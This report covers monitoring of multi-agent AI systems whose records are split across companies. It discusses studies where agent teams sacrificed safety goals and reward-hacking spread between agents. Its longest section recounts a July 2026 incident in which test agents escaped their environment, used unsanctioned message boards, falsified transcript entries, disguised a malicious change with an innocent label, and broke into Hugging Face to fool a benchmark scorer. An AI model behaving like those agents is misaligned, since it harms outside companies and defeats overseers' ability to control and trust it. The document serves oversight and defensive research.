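# Monitoring AI systems that no single observer can see whole

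## How an AI system comes to have no single observer

Monitoring an AI system means checking what it does against rules, or looking for signs of harm, either while it runs or afterwards from its records. This is simplest when one company runs one model and every request and reply passes through that company's servers. In many systems now, however, one job may pass through several copies of a model, a handful of outside services and the computers of two or three companies, each keeping its own records. Nobody then has a record of the whole job, and the job can break a rule even though every party's own checks find nothing wrong.

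An AI *agent* is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending a message, and uses each result to choose the next action. The functions it uses to act are its *tools*. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. The same model can run as thousands of instances at once, each working from its own context, the text it has received and produced so far. In the agent teams built for the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents shared neither their reasoning nor their chat history, and communicated only through messages and files in a common folder.

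An *orchestrator* is an agent or program that splits a job and hands the pieces to others. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the example of Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs separate agents for the web, files, coding and the command line. The survey also warns that such designs can make it hard to tell which component made a consequential choice. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that different companies often build the specialist agents.

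### A purchase with three logs

Suppose a pump manufacturer runs a purchasing agent, a bearing maker runs a sales agent, and a payment service moves the money between them. Protocols for such a deal already exist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers exchange messages. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats the two as signs of a coming economic layer in which agents trade with each other. The purchasing agent accepts a quote of €9,000 for 400 bearings, on the condition that the money moves only after the bearings leave the warehouse. The sales agent sends a dispatch notice. The purchasing agent then instructs the payment service, which releases the money.

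| Party | Its log contains | Its log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its agent's instructions and actions, the messages with the supplier's agent, the payment instruction | Warehouse records, the sales agent's instructions, the payment service's internal checks |
| Supplier | The sales agent's instructions, stock and price lookups, the same messages, the warehouse scan when goods leave | The buyer's budget and approvals, the moment the payment service released the money |
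| Payment service | Two accounts, an amount, a reference, the times of instruction and release | What the money bought, what the agents wrote to each other, whether anything left a warehouse |

No log contains the order of events across all three parties. The warehouse scan and the release of the money are in separate records, with times from separate clocks. No log links the supplier's consignment number to the payment service's transfer number either. To link them, someone has to match the consignment to an order in the supplier's log, the order to a payment reference in the buyer's log, and the reference to a transfer in the payment service's log. Joining the logs can't recover anything a party did but never recorded.

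The *trace* of the purchase is the full record of its events, in order, across all its parts. Each party has only a *local view*, the part of the trace it can observe. A *monitor* is a program or person that checks observed events against a rule or looks for signs of harm. Its *verdict* on whether a rule holds is true, false or not yet decidable. If the rule is that money moves only after dispatch, the buyer's monitor has a dispatch notice to check. But the notice is a message from the supplier's agent and doesn't prove that a lorry has left, so the verdict should be "not yet decidable". To reach a more definite verdict, the monitor would need the scan time, the release time and *linkage*, which is evidence that separate records belong to the same task, agent, user or operator.

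### Links, data and authority

Even when one company runs all the agents, its monitor can miss how their actions combine. For example, the buyer might require a manager's approval for any purchase above €10,000, while two instances of its purchasing agent, in separate sessions, each order €9,000 of bearings for the same project. The company owns both logs, may read them in full and can stop either agent at will. But nothing in either session marks the order as half of a larger one, so a monitor that reads one session at a time passes both. Instances can also affect one another through channels that nobody planned. By Redwood Research's account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, although the company had meant to isolate them from each other.

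With tools and services, the problem is more often missing data. The buyer's log shows a call to the payment service and a one-word reply, "accepted". The buyer can easily connect that call to its own task. But the service may also have run a fraud check, retried a failed transfer or called a fourth company, and the buyer has no record of any of it. A contract can fix part of this, since a customer can ask a service to return more detail or keep it for longer, but it can't recover what the service never recorded.

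An observer in one organization may lack both links and data from another, and also lacks authority over its agents. The supplier, for example, may have told its sales agent to send dispatch notices early. Only the supplier can read that instruction, and it has commercial reasons to keep its logs private. If a buyer learned of the practice, it could withhold payment or take its business elsewhere, but it couldn't correct the agent or switch it off. The law may not help much either. Anita Srinivasan argues that the liability rules now being drafted assume a single agent, and that this assumption no longer fits how agents are used in practice.

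### Why sound parts can make an unsound whole

In two versions of the purchase, the dispatch notice goes out at 9:45 and the payment service releases the money at 10:00. In the first, the lorry leaves at 9:50. In the second, the supplier's agent sends the notice when it prints the shipping label, and the lorry doesn't leave until 16:40. Only the first purchase keeps the rule, but the buyer and the payment service have identical records in both, so they couldn't tell the two apart even by pooling everything they hold.

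Each component also did what its owner built it to do. The sales agent announced that a label had been printed, the purchasing agent paid when it received that notice, and the service executed a valid instruction. The fault lies in the relation between two events in different places, so no test of a single component would catch it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups.

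Srinivasan and colleagues measured a failure of this kind. They gave the same jobs to a single coding agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager split each job into eight modules, and the coders could not message one another. One job was to write a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The classifier was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no classifier could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone brings the average to $1,080 a patient.

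The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice, and in the teams it was mostly safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tried, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The pattern reversed on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't infer a team's safety from its model's safety, or even from the same team's record on another task. The work followed up on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found across 12 tasks that groups of agents met business goals better than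 single agents but were less aligned.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. Coders kept to their own modules, and teams were less likely than a lone agent to run the assembled classifier on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to attempt a repair when they did notice. Statistically adjusting for those three behaviours shrank the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7, so diffusion of responsibility is probably one cause among several. The study also used only Anthropic models, and the researchers had made the conflict between the goals unavoidable.

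Still, all nine agents could read the shared files, and any of them could have found the missed patients there. Mutual review and a group chat did not reliably fix the problem. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent assigned to check the whole system and allowed to change any file in it.

Agents can also make each other behave worse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code just to pass them. An honest agent could either fail the test or stop and report the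 fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling team members that code which passes the visible tests counts as accepted. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Another experiment used networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

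The most important result for monitoring is that cheating spread between agents even though a reviewer rejected nearly all of it. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is about as well as a local check can do. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated anyway. A monitor limited to one agent's session would catch the cheat but not detect that it had spread from another agent. To detect the spread, it would need to know which files the agent had read and who had written them.

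The effect is not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments began with a cheat the researcher had planted, and every task was the same type of programming problem. The figures are therefore better evidence of how a cheat spreads than of how often one starts in ordinary use.

### Could general capability arise in a group?

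A group of AI systems might have capabilities that none of its members has, just as it can cause harm that no member causes alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make this case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform. They observe that most safety methods assume AGI will arrive as one model controlled by one developer, who can test it before release. They ask what happens if it instead arrives as a "patchwork" of narrower agents.

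Tomašev and colleagues start from the observation that AI skills are uneven. Agents differ in their tools and in the software around the model, and tuning an agent for one field tends to make it less capable in others. Frontier models are also too expensive for most jobs, so buyers settle for cheaper specialists. Protocols such as MCP and A2A then let these specialists find one another and pass work along. In the paper's example, one agent plans a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis, before the first writes up the result. None of them could have produced the report alone. If enough kinds of work were divided this way, the group would have general abilities even though each agent remained narrow. Tomašev and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning it, either slowly or suddenly when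 a better orchestrator appears, and that people might not recognize it at first because there would be no single system to evaluate.

The main doubt is whether groups of agents coordinate well enough to get there before a single model does. In *Organizing Intelligence*, also from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) judge current models fairly poor at coordinating and cite benchmark work in which multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that need several steps of inference when both were allowed the same amount of reasoning text. This suggests that some of the reported advantage of teams comes from extra computing.

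In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems there, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that using many agents allows more thinking in parallel but loses some efficiency because no single agent has all the context. According to Imas and colleagues, Brown gives coordination less than 10% of the credit for recent breakthroughs and attributes the rest to the strength of the single model.

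On the evidence of 2026, a single strong model looks like a likelier source of general ability than coordinated agents. *Position* (2026), which defends coordinated agents as a path to AGI, counters that no single model leads on every benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the idea of coordination to a later stage, in which agents that are already general combine into something more capable than any of them. Even if general ability comes from a single model, monitoring gets little easier, because 10,000 instances of that model would spread their work over 10,000 contexts, just as narrow specialists would.

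Tomašev and colleagues propose detecting a patchwork AGI by watching the network of interactions for clusters of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone. They imagine doing this inside an enclosed market, where every agent has a registered identity tied to a legal owner and a tamper-proof ledger records every transaction. The pump maker, the bearing supplier and the payment service do not operate in such a market. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that central oversight of large multi-agent systems may not be possible.

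Their monitors have to settle for something less, and several questions are still open. One is what they must share, which could be the time of one warehouse scan or the sales agent's whole log. Another is who gets to see it, since the supplier might show a trusted third party what it would never show a customer. A third is how fast they must share it, because an answer at 9:55 stops a bad payment, while an answer at the end of the month only documents it. The last is who may act on the result if the buyer has the grievance, the supplier controls the agent, and only the payment service can hold the money.

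## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the agents were looking for ways to cheat on it. For a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI had the agents' records and Hugging Face had records of the damage, but neither company knew that the records were from the same incident.

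Four main accounts describe the incident. Hugging Face, the victim, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline, on July 27. OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), both appeared on August 26. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

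Two more companies, JFrog and Modal, were unintentionally involved. JFrog makes Artifactory, a server program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install packages without accessing the internet, but the agents used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. Modal rents out cloud computing. One of its customers had left an application there open to the public, and the agents took it over and used it as a base.

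| Party | What it could see | First signal | What it lacked | When its evidence met the others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' reasoning and actions, the message board, its own network | A team's observation around May 26 | Events inside Hugging Face | July 20, with Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | Its own servers, and later the logs that the agents left at Modal | Linked anomalies in its security data, by July 13 | The model, its operator and its reasoning | July 13 with Modal, July 20 with OpenAI |
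| JFrog | Its product's code and the flaw reports it received | OpenAI's flaw report of July 6 | Activity on OpenAI's copy of Artifactory | From July 6, one flaw at a time |
| Modal | Its platform and the customer's use of it | Hugging Face's message of July 13, the earliest contact on record | Who was using the customer's application, and why | July 13, with Hugging Face |
| METR and Redwood investigators | About 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message board | None of their own; they agreed the inquiry's scope with OpenAI on July 29 | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, and nearly all records from before July 7 | July 29 to August 16, at OpenAI's offices |

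### From the first notes to the August reports

In the agents' first known message to one another, on May 12, an agent in a training run asked whether any other agent had a file it was missing. Others found the note and left their own. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet, which OpenAI had forbidden. OpenAI reports that around that date an internal team noticed both the internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't say in the report whom the team told, but it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

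On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' traffic knocked out Artifactory late on July 4, and a second alert followed on July 5. This time responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and told JFrog about the flaw on July 6. The incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had identified it on June 27. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

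Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and had new message boards running the same day. The earliest action Hugging Face later recovered dates from July 9. On July 10 an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on one of the boards, and early Saturday, July 11, agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's production servers. By Sunday they controlled parts of several internal systems. On Monday, July 13, Hugging Face cut off their access and contacted Modal, which shut them out of the customer's application.

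When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not name the model or the operator. It wrote that the model might have been a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone can download. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

On July 19, OpenAI's security staff received a third alert, about odd requests involving Artifactory's access roles. Nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. About five and a half hours later, responders began shutting down ExploitGym. While reviewing files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, they found Hugging Face credentials. On July 20 they wrote to Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. It said its own investigation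 had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

Those three matches were the link. Agents had taken some credentials from public pages where anyone might have found them, so a match on credentials alone was only a hint. The server name was much stronger evidence. OpenAI disclosed its connection to the attack on July 21. The day before, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that his company probably caught the attack before its "initiating humans" joined in, a sensible guess given what Hugging Face could see.

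### How Hugging Face rebuilt its timeline

Hugging Face's monitoring had a smaller version of the same problem. The company uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise, and it says it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals. The security training organization SANS notes that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. The July disclosure fits that account. The repairs it lists include alerting that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and the agents had done most of their damage over a weekend.

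Investigators reconstructed the intrusion from Hugging Face's own logs and some of the agents' logs. Hugging Face's logs came from its dataset-processing machines and its API. The company retrieved the agents' logs from the hijacked application at Modal while it was pushing the agents out. These recorded the agents' side of the exchange, including commands that never touched Hugging Face. Investigators worked out which command each entry in the agents' logs represented, then looked for its effect in Hugging Face's logs. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, according to the summary of the *Anatomy* reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

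People could not have read all of that in time, so Hugging Face used AI to analyze it. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because a defender's request full of attack code looks much like an attacker's. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days and did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside its systems. The records were also noisy, and SANS describes responders picking through agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malware.

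The July 16 disclosure already mentions an attacker log of more than 17,000 events, so Hugging Face had apparently recovered most of this material within three days of ending the intrusion. By then it could describe the attacker's actions in detail. The records at Modal let it trace the attack one step back from its own servers, but the next step led into OpenAI's network.

The later reports suggest that the reconstruction got the attack's rough shape right. An interactive replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* shows a spike in activity on the third day, July 11. Wijk and colleagues found that message-board traffic peaked on the same day in separate records supplied by OpenAI. The count of 17,600 actions is a minimum, however, because it includes only those Hugging Face could recover, and the agents had other routes to its servers.

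Hugging Face's view of the attack was less useful for working out who was attacking and why. The *Anatomy* refers to "the agent" and infers that it wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, counted about 700 agents in the attack. In their reading, most wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and many had already concluded that their task was impossible. OpenAI's figures support this last point: no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI's report nevertheless describes the motive much as Hugging Face did, as finding solutions online. The difference matters to a defender because an intruder looking for solutions should leave once it has them, while one trying to understand a scorer has reason to keep looking.

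### What the outside investigators could count

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which they pieced together into over 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. The transcripts covered the vast majority of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with its cybersecurity filters off.

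To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. However, most transcripts had small gaps and some broke off early, so the records captured a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. Some of the gaps arose because the agents' computing environments occasionally reset, which wiped the latest part of a transcript. Agents also exchanged some messages in places that the copied board didn't cover. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the illicit traffic through Artifactory, which Wijk and colleagues thought plausible but didn't check closely.

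The earlier message board is a larger gap in the investigators' evidence. OpenAI told them that switching to a new server on July 6 had erased it. But OpenAI's report says the company preserved the old server's storage, and it gives dates for individual messages from May and June, so some of the evidence must have survived. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, so their figures describe the week of the attack and can't show how the agents' cooperation developed.

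Some of the surviving records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96, one or more recorded actions didn't match what the agent had done. Agents falsified these entries in experiments meant to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they add that subtler tampering would be harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those monitors read something other than the transcripts OpenAI handed over, and neither report establishes that. A tamper-evident log would have helped little in these cases, because it reveals changes made after an entry is written, and these entries were wrong from the start.

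The order of events is uncertain too. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI looked up. The estimates are good enough to show the attack building over a day, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents discovered something first.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so the investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They used an estimated $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to point out that an agent had deceived Hugging Face by putting an innocent-looking label on a malicious change. Semafor quotes Greenblatt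 half-jokingly calling the project a "slop-vestigation". The report's large counts, which rest on thousands of simple classifications, are probably more reliable than its accounts of what particular agents intended.

### Missing evidence or unconnected evidence?

The dates mostly support the explanation that the discovery came late because the evidence was in pieces that nobody put together, which could be remedied by sharing more of it. They give less support to the explanation that the evidence didn't exist, which would call for better logging. The dates also point to a failure inside OpenAI that neither explanation covers.

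Together, the two companies had the evidence, but they hadn't connected it. No amount of logging at Hugging Face would have recorded who had launched the agents, and OpenAI's records held only what the agents did and brought back. Once the companies compared a few identifiers, they made the connection in less than a day. They could have made it sooner, since they were already in touch on July 17, when OpenAI asked about its own data, and the stolen credentials were in the outside storage account by then. But OpenAI had no reason to look there until the alert of July 19, and Hugging Face had no reason to suspect a worried customer. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date when Hugging Face first came across the server name, so it's unclear whether Hugging Face had that clue when the companies spoke.

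On July 10, an agent posted Hugging Face credentials to a board on a server that OpenAI owned, about 19 hours before agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face. A single person reading the board that day could have warned Hugging Face in time, but no one was reading it. OpenAI had a program for monitoring models' reasoning, but it focused on employees' use of coding agents and paid less attention to research runs like this one.

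Staff had also failed to pass on what they knew. One team saw the message board in May and other staff identified it in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it in July. They all worked for the same company, so no contract or trade secret prevented them from sharing the information.

The June 27 decision is the hardest to attribute to a lack of information. Two weeks before the break-in, the responders had connected the alert to the test, the test to the message board, and the board to movement through the network. They understood most of what was happening and chose to let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Perhaps the activity looked harmless because ExploitGym exists to make agents hack things, and a network scan could pass for an agent doing its job. A more complete log would not have changed the outcome unless it had also changed the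 responders' judgment.

Missing evidence limited what people could learn afterwards. For example, at about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's chief coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them, but couldn't establish what it was. The board already had little activity by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. A defender watching only its own servers could easily have concluded that its countermeasures caused a decline that began elsewhere.

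### What OpenAI says would have stopped it

OpenAI argues that the test conditions were unusual and that the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the behaviour. It had switched off several of these safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The three parts of OpenAI's claim rest on different evidence.

OpenAI says that classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous hacking requests, would have flagged the models' ExploitGym output as unsafe. That is very likely true, and Wijk and colleagues also think the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. But a filter against hacking would also flag an honest attempt at ExploitGym, because the test asks for working exploits. It could have prevented the incident by preventing the test, but it would not have distinguished a cheating agent from an obedient one.

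OpenAI's second piece of evidence is an experiment it ran after the incident. When the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's coding product uses, their tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls this result preliminary, and because it designed the test with this incident in mind, the result is better evidence about a repeat of these events than about a new kind of misbehaviour. The third safeguard is "auto-review", in which another model checks risky actions before they run. OpenAI replayed records from the incident through auto-review and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

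OpenAI has since introduced monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company says that if these monitors had been running in July, they would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents were blunt in their reasoning about cheating. Although they often worked to get round automatic security checks, Wijk and colleagues found very little sign that they were trying to hide from people. A future model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch this way. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of June 27 reached the right people 14 days before the breach but did not prevent it.

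The planned changes address that problem more directly than the claims do. OpenAI intends to extend reasoning monitors to every workload in which a model has tools, and to send a notification within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts will page staff at any hour. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity, which reverses the default that applied in June. OpenAI is also building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once and to end a test automatically when nobody answers. Unauthorized coordination between agents or between runs will trigger escalation on its own, and a new protocol will specify who may order a shutdown.

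These measures would help OpenAI see more, but Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog would still depend on OpenAI to tell them what it found. The plan mentions notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which is well short of a standing arrangement for shared incident reporting. JFrog's experience shows the limits of such notification. It learned of one flaw on July 6 and could start on a repair, while agents at OpenAI went on to find more flaws in the same product. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that by July 28, JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws.

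### How independent was the outside investigation?

The METR and Redwood inquiry was the only one in which people outside OpenAI read the agents' reasoning at length and then published their own findings. OpenAI set the inquiry's boundaries and chose the dates it covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out both the first message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company investigated, or whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the inquiry, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version.

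A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* concluded that nobody should regard the report as truly independent. The commenter argued that METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill to take part in the next investigation, so OpenAI gets credit for openness without facing real scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators' work but criticized OpenAI's terms.

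The investigators acknowledge much of this. They write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the credits, and the investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their findings except where the report says otherwise. OpenAI also responded when they objected to gaps in the evidence. They began with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected and, after two further invitations, finished with about 1,300, which led them to revise the report substantially. OpenAI would probably not have handed over so many more transcripts if it had been bent on controlling the result. However, the investigators could request records only by describing them, and OpenAI's staff retrieved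 them.

The restrictions on scope weakened the August report more than the redactions did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarizes METR's July proposal for what an investigation of this kind should cover. The first part is the agents' behaviour during the incident. The second is the causes of that behaviour, including whether particular training runs had rewarded it, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. The August report deals with most of the first part and leaves out the second. In its own discussion of causes, OpenAI says that cheating and the probing of off-limits systems increased over the training runs that led to its research model, but no outsider has checked those findings.

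Only OpenAI has described the events that matter most for monitoring: what its team saw in May, why the on-call staff let the test run on in June, and how its leaders could be unaware of the message board in July. METR and Redwood had no power to demand the internal messages from those weeks, but a prosecutor might. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and in August Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the country's main computer-crime law.

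## Several local monitors checking one temporal rule

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records only after the break-in ended, when people compared a few identifiers. If the parties can write a rule in advance, programs can do some of this comparison while the system runs. *Runtime verification* checks a running system's events against a formal rule. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) shows how several monitors can do this together when each receives only some of the events and no central monitor receives them all.

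Suppose the pump manufacturer places an order above €10,000, so a manager has to approve it before the payment service releases any money. The buyer's monitor receives approvals and the payment service's monitor receives payments, but neither receives both.

### The payment rule in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Time runs in numbered rounds, and in each round every basic statement, such as "approve" or "pay", is either true or false. The operator G in front of a statement means that it holds in every round from now on. F means that it holds in some round, now or later. The payment rule needs a third operator, U for "until". The formula p U q requires that q happens in some round and that p holds in every round before it. With ¬ for "not", the rule is:

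(¬pay) U approve

The formula allows a payment in the same round as the approval, because "no payment" has to hold only in earlier rounds. If a round lasts an hour, the money could leave 50 minutes before the manager approves. The formula also requires an approval at some point, so an order that nobody approves or pays never satisfies it.

A monitor must judge a rule from the events so far. Its verdict is true if the rule will hold however events continue, false if the rule will fail however they continue, and undecided otherwise. For the payment rule, an approval with no earlier payment makes the verdict true, and a payment with no earlier approval makes it false. Some rules always stay undecided, such as "every request eventually gets a reply", because a pending request may still get a reply and a new request may go unanswered.

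### Rewriting the rule after each round

Bauer and Falcone's method uses *formula progression*. After each round, the monitor replaces its formula with one that the remaining rounds must satisfy. For p U q ("p until q"), the replacement follows from the definition of "until". The formula holds now if q is true in this round, or if p is true in this round and p U q holds from the next round on.

R stands for the payment rule. In a round with no events, "approve" is false and "no payment" is true, so R becomes "false, or (true and R)", which simplifies to R. An approval turns R into "true". A payment without an approval gives "false, or (false and R)", which is false. A single monitor that receives both approvals and payments can check the rule with these steps alone.

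This procedure fails with two monitors because an event missing from one monitor's records may still have happened elsewhere. The buyer's monitor never receives payments, so if it marked "pay" as false whenever it had no record of one, it would pass every order. Bauer and Falcone therefore changed the step for statements that belong to another component. The buyer's monitor replaces "pay" with prev(pay), meaning "a payment happened one round ago", an obligation about the past that only a monitor with the right records can settle. It then sends its whole formula to the payment monitor and keeps an empty placeholder. A monitor that receives a formula joins it to its own with "and", then rewrites the result using the new round's events and its stored records of earlier rounds.

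In the table below, nothing happens in round 0, the payment service pays in round 1, and the manager approves too late, in round 2. The two monitors exchange formulas after rounds 0 and 1. In these formulas, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

| Round | Event | Buyer's monitor ends the round with | Payment monitor ends the round with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | ¬prev(pay) ∧ R | prev(approve) ∨ R |
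| 1 | Payment | ¬prev(pay) ∧ R | prev(approve) |
| 2 | Approval | False | False |

After round 0, the buyer's monitor has observed no approval, so the rule is satisfied only if there was also no payment and R holds from then on. The payment monitor has observed no payment, so either an approval has already come or R must hold from then on.

In round 1, the payment monitor first evaluates the obligation it has just received. Its records show no payment in round 0, so that part is true and only R remains. It then rewrites R using the new payment. This makes the "no payment" branch false and leaves prev(approve), so the rule can still hold only if the manager approved in the same round as the payment. The buyer's monitor finds no approval in either round and ends round 1 with the formula it had before.

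In round 2 the buyer's monitor receives prev(approve) and looks up round 1. It finds no approval, so the verdict is false. The approval in round 2 makes no difference, because the obligation refers to round 1. The payment monitor also reaches "false" in round 2, since the formula it receives requires no payment in round 1.

The violation happened in round 1 and the verdict came in round 2, whereas a central monitor with both sets of events would have returned it at once. For n components, Bauer and Falcone prove that local monitors reach a verdict at most n rounds after a central monitor would have, and that each needs to store only its last n rounds of events. The delay grows with n because a monitor can send only one message per round, so obligations meant for several others must queue. In their own three-component example, the rule is that a, b and c must at some point occur together.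 They do in round 1, and the monitors report it in round 3. Bauer and Falcone also prove that the local monitors never return a "true" or "false" that a central monitor would not.

### What the messages cost and what they reveal

Bauer and Falcone designed the method for systems such as cars, where many small computers share one communication line and constant reporting to a central point would crowd out urgent traffic. So they measured success by the number of messages. They simulated three components, each with one basic statement of its own, and compared their algorithm with a central monitor that received a message from every component in every round. They tested 1,000 random formulas at each of six sizes, and another 1,000 for each of nine patterns common in real specifications.

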